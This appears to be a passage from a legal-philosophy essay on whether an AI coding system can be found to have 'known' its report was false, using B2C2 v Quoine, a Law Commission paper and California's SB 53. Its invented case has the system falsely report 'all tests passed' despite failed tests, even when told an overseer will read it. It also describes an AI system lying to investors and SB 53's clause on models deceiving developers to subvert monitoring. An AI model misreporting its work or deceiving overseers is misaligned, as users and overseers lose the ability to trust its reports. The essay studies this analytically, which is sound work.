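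Four of the five judges held that when deterministic programs make a contract, a court should ask what the programmer knew. Such a program always produces the same output from the same input, and the judges added that B2C2's could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. They would count anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, since otherwise a programmer could discover a mistake, leave the program running and profit from it. It would have been enough if Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and had set out to exploit that, even if he hadn't foreseen these particular trades. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect his own system and had not thought in any detail about how anyone might come to accept it. The majority accepted this finding, so Quoine's defence failed.

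The majority distinguished actual knowledge from constructive knowledge. Someone has constructive knowledge of whatever a reasonable person in their position would have known, even if nobody can prove that they knew it. Actual knowledge is what the person did know, but a court can infer it from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have noticed. Actual knowledge also includes wilful blindness, which means deliberately ignoring the obvious. These are rules about how to prove knowledge, and both interpretivists and representationalists could accept them.

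A tribunal can usually infer that a trader noticed what a reasonable person would have noticed, because most people notice what is obvious to others in their position. The same inference is much weaker for a coding system, which may be shown three failures and continue as if they hadn't happened.

The majority's focus on the programmer doesn't transfer easily to such a system either. Engineers could make the coding system deterministic by fixing its random choices. But nobody wrote a rule for what it should report after three failures, so its makers' intentions would still be a poor guide to why it wrote "all tests passed". The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that one could say had "a mind of [their] own".

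The majority's reasoning could still apply to the people involved. Suppose the company had learned that its coding system often reported a pass regardless of what the log contained, and kept using it anyway. A court could then find that the company knew about this type of error, without finding anything about what the system knew.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the majority's test required something close to prophecy, because Boonen would have had to know in advance that his price could attract only mistaken buyers. Mance would have asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening that night. He found the answer obvious because Boonen had emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Computers, Mance wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who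 use them have not agreed to be bound by every malfunction. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades, and that his surprise suggested he had not planned to exploit anybody's mistake.

Mance's test concerns what B2C2 would have known with information it did not have, and he did not claim that it knew of the mistake during the night. Showing Boonen the trades would have given him a new belief rather than revealed an old one. Similarly, if a coding system admits the failures when a developer confronts it with the log, it may be expressing a new belief rather than one it already had.

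A tribunal that applied Mance's test to the coding system would not need any of the experiments, because any engineer who saw the log beside the report would know at once that the report was false, whatever had gone on inside the system. A rule about constructive knowledge would produce much the same result. The tribunal would need to find out whether the system had taken in the failures only if the rule required the system to have actual knowledge.

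### Whose knowledge counts

According to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), English law has no such rule. The Commission recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, but it published this discussion paper to raise awareness and made no proposals in it. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. When a claim or an offence requires knowledge, the relevant person must have had that knowledge.

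The Commission gives an example of how this could leave nobody liable. A company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's products, so it makes them. No human reads the messages before they go out. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter certain agreements. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that the company knew of statements that none of its employees had seen. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it, which might also be hard if the system had performed well in tests.

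The Commission's example doesn't establish that the system knew the messages were false. The system may have learned only that messages of a certain kind bring in more signatures, without representing them as false. Even a finding that the system knew wouldn't automatically make the company guilty, because a company is generally criminally liable only if a court can attribute a human being's state of mind to it, or if some special provision applies.

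Legislators could close the gap without mentioning the system's knowledge, for instance by making the company liable for failing to check its messages. The Commission also points out that not every gap needs closing, since the law already leaves some harms without anyone to blame. It raises the radical option of giving AI systems some form of legal personality. That would allow people to sue the coding system, but would not settle whether it knew about the failed tests. Companies have long had legal personality, and courts still usually look for a person whose knowledge they can treat as the company's.

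In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consulted on a legal statement about liability for harm from AI. Sharman and Lanzkron, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement*, describe the statement as covering the private law of England and Wales. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that it starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be legally responsible.

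### Deception that developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, refers directly to deception by an AI model. It requires companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. One kind of incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

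The text enacted in 2025 does not define "deceptive techniques", and the clause does not require that the model know anything. It is less clear whether the clause requires a purpose. We can call an insect's camouflage deceptive without supposing that the insect wants to mislead birds, and a company could read "deceptive techniques" in the same way. But "to subvert" suggests an aim. A company that read the words that way would have to decide whether its model was trying to escape monitoring or had merely behaved in a way that defeated it. The reading that requires no aim seems to suit the law better, because the report is meant to warn the authorities early and a company has only 15 days to file it.

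By contrast, a developer's state of mind matters under the same act when the developer itself misleads people. The act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that breaks the act may have to pay a penalty, which is a reason to ask about its good faith, whereas a finding that a model used deceptive techniques only triggers a report. The difference therefore doesn't imply that legislators thought models have no minds.

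Another clause comes closer to attributing a state of mind to a model. The catastrophes that the act covers include those in which a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". In a human, these crimes require a guilty mind as well as an outward act. The clause doesn't specify whether a court should assume that the hypothetical human had the usual guilty mind, so that only the model's outward conduct matters, or ask which intentions would make the best sense of that conduct in a human, much as an interpretivist would.

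The false report about the payment software would not fall under SB 53, because it misled the programmers using the system, not the company that trained the model, and the loss was far from catastrophic.

Ziosi notes in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California has since passed laws on independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and on a state register of AI auditors. In November 2026 the state also published recommendations to expand incident reporting, which are not yet law. The new laws concern who checks AI systems and how independent those checkers must be. They do not make liability depend on what a system knew, but if another law did, the organisations they cover might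 be able to run the tests a tribunal would need.

### Four records in an invented case

Suppose a statute makes a company liable for a false report if its AI system knew the report was false, and the customer has to prove this. The tribunal has the tests rerun, and three still fail. Experts then restart the coding system 20 times from just before its report. Each time, its session contains the original log, and it learns that an overseer will read what it writes. In 18 of the 20 runs, it reports that all tests passed.

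The experts can also run a next-step test. They restart the system from the same moment, but instead of asking for a report they give it a new feature to build, which will work only if the three faulty functions do. They never mention the tests, and they count how often the system repairs the functions first. The 18 false reports are part of each of these four invented records, which otherwise differ:

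- Record A: in the next-step test, the system repairs the functions in 19 of 20 runs.
- Record B: it repairs them in 1 of 20 runs.
- Record C: the tribunal did not order the next-step test. Two explanations fit the reports and the original session equally well. On one, the system knew about the failures. On the other, it had not taken them in, and was following a template for reports that begins "All tests passed".
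- Record D: the system behaves as in Record B, but a probe detects the failures in its activations just before it writes its report.

In the table, behavioural interpretivists consider only what the system does and would do, while other interpretivists also consider how it works inside.

| Record | Behavioural interpretivism | Interpretivism given all physical facts | Representationalism | Missing test that could change the finding |
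|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knew | It knew, unless its mechanism rules out belief | It probably knew | Repeat the next-step test with a log that shows no failures |
| B | It did not know | It did not know, unless its inner workings point the other way | It probably did not know | Tell it that the functions are broken |
| C | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Run the next-step test |
| D | It did not know | It probably did not know | Undecided | Alter the state that the probe detects |

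On Record A, all three views support a finding that the system knew. Its repairs make sense if it believed that the functions were faulty, and the best explanation of its reports is then that it wrote something it believed to be false. A representationalist will add that such steady repairs are good evidence of an inner state that tracks the failures and guides the system's behavior. They may want to confirm that the same state was active when the system wrote its reports, since the new task might have prompted it to reread the log. The figure of 19 in 20 measures how consistently the system acts as one would expect if it had registered the failures, and should not be read as a 95% probability that it knew.

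The finding still depends on what the system does when the log shows that every test passed, and nobody ordered runs to check this. Suppose the system habitually rewrites old functions before building on them, and does so in 18 of 20 such runs. Then the failures made almost no difference, and Record A is no evidence of knowledge on any of the three views. If the system instead leaves the functions alone, the finding is much stronger. Changing the log to list three other functions as failing would also test whether the system's belief was based on the log.

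Record B supports the opposite conclusion. The system keeps building on functions that will not work, so a behavioural interpreter does not need the belief that they are faulty to explain what it does. But conduct also depends on what the system wants and can do. It may have registered the failures but been indifferent to whether the new feature worked, or it may have been unable to write the repair. The experts could check by telling it outright that the functions are broken. If it then repairs them in 19 of 20 runs, it was able and willing to do so, and its earlier inaction suggests that it had not taken in the log. If it still repairs them in only 1 of 20, its inaction is weak evidence about what it believed, and an interpreter should go back to being undecided.

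The tribunal should also look at the two runs in which the system told the overseer about the failures. They show that the log can influence what the system writes, so even on Record B it would be an exaggeration to call the system insensitive to test results. An interpretivist might call this a case of in-between believing, which would not support a finding that the system knew.

### What the probe adds

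Record D is the most likely to divide the three views, though less than it first seems to. A behavioural interpretivist will say that nothing relevant has changed since Record B, because what the probe detects makes no difference to the conduct on record. An interpretivist who uses all the physical facts must take the probe into account but, like a representationalist, will worry that it may have found only a trace of the log that the system ignores, as in the grid game.

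So the experts should alter the state to record a pass. If the reports and the repairs do not change, all three views will usually imply that the state was not a belief.

Suppose instead that the alteration changes the reports, so that the system gives the number of tests passed, which it normally leaves out. The failures had apparently been influencing its wording, which begins to support the claim that it knew about them and was hiding them. A representationalist will take this seriously. A behavioural interpretivist could discover much the same thing without examining the network's internals, by giving the system a clean log and comparing the reports. The probe would then have helped the experts decide what to test, and both sides would again be interpreting similar evidence.

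The views conflict if the state normally leads systems of this kind to repair their code, but something in this one blocks it. Lewis, who thought that a defective calculator could still have a number in its register, could say that the system believed the tests had failed. Representationalists who think that a belief needs only the role that states of its kind normally play could agree with him. A behavioural interpretivist would disagree, because this system never acts on the failures and never would. More tests of the system could not settle the disagreement, since both sides already agree about what it does and what is inside it. The tribunal would have to decide what the statute means by "knew". If the statute exists to make companies pass on information that their systems can use, a blocked state hardly seems enough.

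On the evidence before the tribunal, however, the choice of theory affects the wording of the finding more than the outcome. Only Record A supports a finding that the system knew. On Record D, the customer would lose under either theory, because a behavioural interpretivist would find that the system did not know, and a representationalist would say only that nobody has shown that it did.

### How a burden of proof deals with a tie

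A tribunal can't postpone its decision until the evidence improves, so it has to decide Record C by the burden of proof. The customer must prove that the system knew. The Law Commission notes that the usual standard in private law is the balance of probabilities, while criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If knowing and following a template are equally likely on the evidence, the customer has not shown that knowing is more likely, and the claim fails. Similarly, Quoine's defence failed partly because it had no evidence that Boonen had learned about the trouble on the exchange before the trades.

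Two explanations can fit a record equally well without being equally likely. The odds between them after considering the record are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one explanation predicts the record than the other. If they predict it equally well, this factor is 1 and the odds do not change, so a tribunal that began at 50% ends at 50%. But suppose earlier research had shown that 70% of such false reports come from systems that had registered the failures. If the tribunal accepted that research as a guide to this case, it would begin at 70% and the record would leave it there, above the civil standard. Courts are often reluctant to decide what happened on one occasion from general statistics alone, and here the tribunal has a better option.

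The tribunal can order the next-step test. Suppose a system that has registered the failures repairs the functions 90% of the time, and one that hasn't repairs them 10% of the time. If the odds that the system had registered the failures were even before the test, one run that ended in a repair would raise them to nine to one. The test may take only an afternoon, so a tribunal with the power to order it would have little excuse for relying on the burden of proof instead.

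If the tribunal has to decide on Record C, it should state in its order that the customer has not proved that the system knew. It should not state that the system did not know, because the record supports that claim no more than its opposite. If a statute reversed the burden and presumed that a system knew what was in its log unless the company proved otherwise, the company would lose on the same record. Two tribunals that reached these opposite results under different statutes would not contradict each other, since neither would have found anything about what the system believed.

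The customer bears the burden of proof, so the claim fails if the evidence before the tribunal supports the two interpretations equally well. Usually a further test would show which one is better. But it is possible that every test anyone could run, and every fact about the network, would leave them equally good. Interpretivists may then say that it is indeterminate whether the system knew. The customer still could not prove that it knew, and no further evidence could change that.

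### Questions for an appeal

Someone challenging a tribunal's finding could be asking whether it is final, whether the record justified it, or whether it is correct, and the answers can differ.

Suppose the tribunal had Record A and found that the system knew. The time for an appeal then runs out. A year later an engineer repeats the next-step test with a clean log and discovers that the system rewrites the functions just as often. The finding is final, so the company still has to pay unless the law allows the case to be reopened. The finding was also reasonable given the record, though one could criticise the tribunal for not asking for a clean log. But it was probably incorrect, or at least the main reason for thinking it correct has gone.

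With Record C, a tribunal's finding could be true but unjustified. The tribunal might infer from the falsity of the system's report alone that the system knew, which the record does not justify. If the company appeals in time, the appeal court should overturn the finding on that record, even if the system did know. Someone might later run the next-step test and find that the system nearly always repairs the functions when the log shows failures and never does when the log shows none. That result would vindicate the finding, even though the tribunal had no good reason to make it.

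Appeal courts mostly consider whether the record justified a finding, and even then they tend to defer to the judge who heard the evidence. In the Singapore case, the majority said it should be slow to overturn the trial judge's findings about Boonen, because it had not heard the evidence at trial or worked through its details as he had. The first reason is weaker for findings about an AI system, because appeal judges can't observe a witness's demeanour at trial but can read the same logs and reports as the tribunal. The second still applies, because working out what hundreds of pages of reruns show takes time and often expert help.

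An appeal court can also accept the facts and reject the legal conclusion. The Singapore majority agreed that the buyers had believed they were trading near the market price, but disagreed with the trial judge about how to classify that mistake. It considered the mistake to be about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the contracts. A court might likewise accept that the coding system registered the failures and still hold that registering them is not enough for "knew" in the statute. That would correct an error of law, and the tribunal's findings about what the system did and what its activations contained could stand.

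On Record D, lawyers could therefore agree that a finding was final and that the tribunal had reasoned well from its evidence, but still disagree about whether the finding was correct. If the state the probe detected was blocked as described above, a behavioural interpretivist would say that the system did not know, while someone who followed Lewis might say that it did. If the lawyers also disagreed about which of these senses of "know" the statute used, the appeal court would have to interpret the statute before it could tell whether the tribunal had made a mistake.
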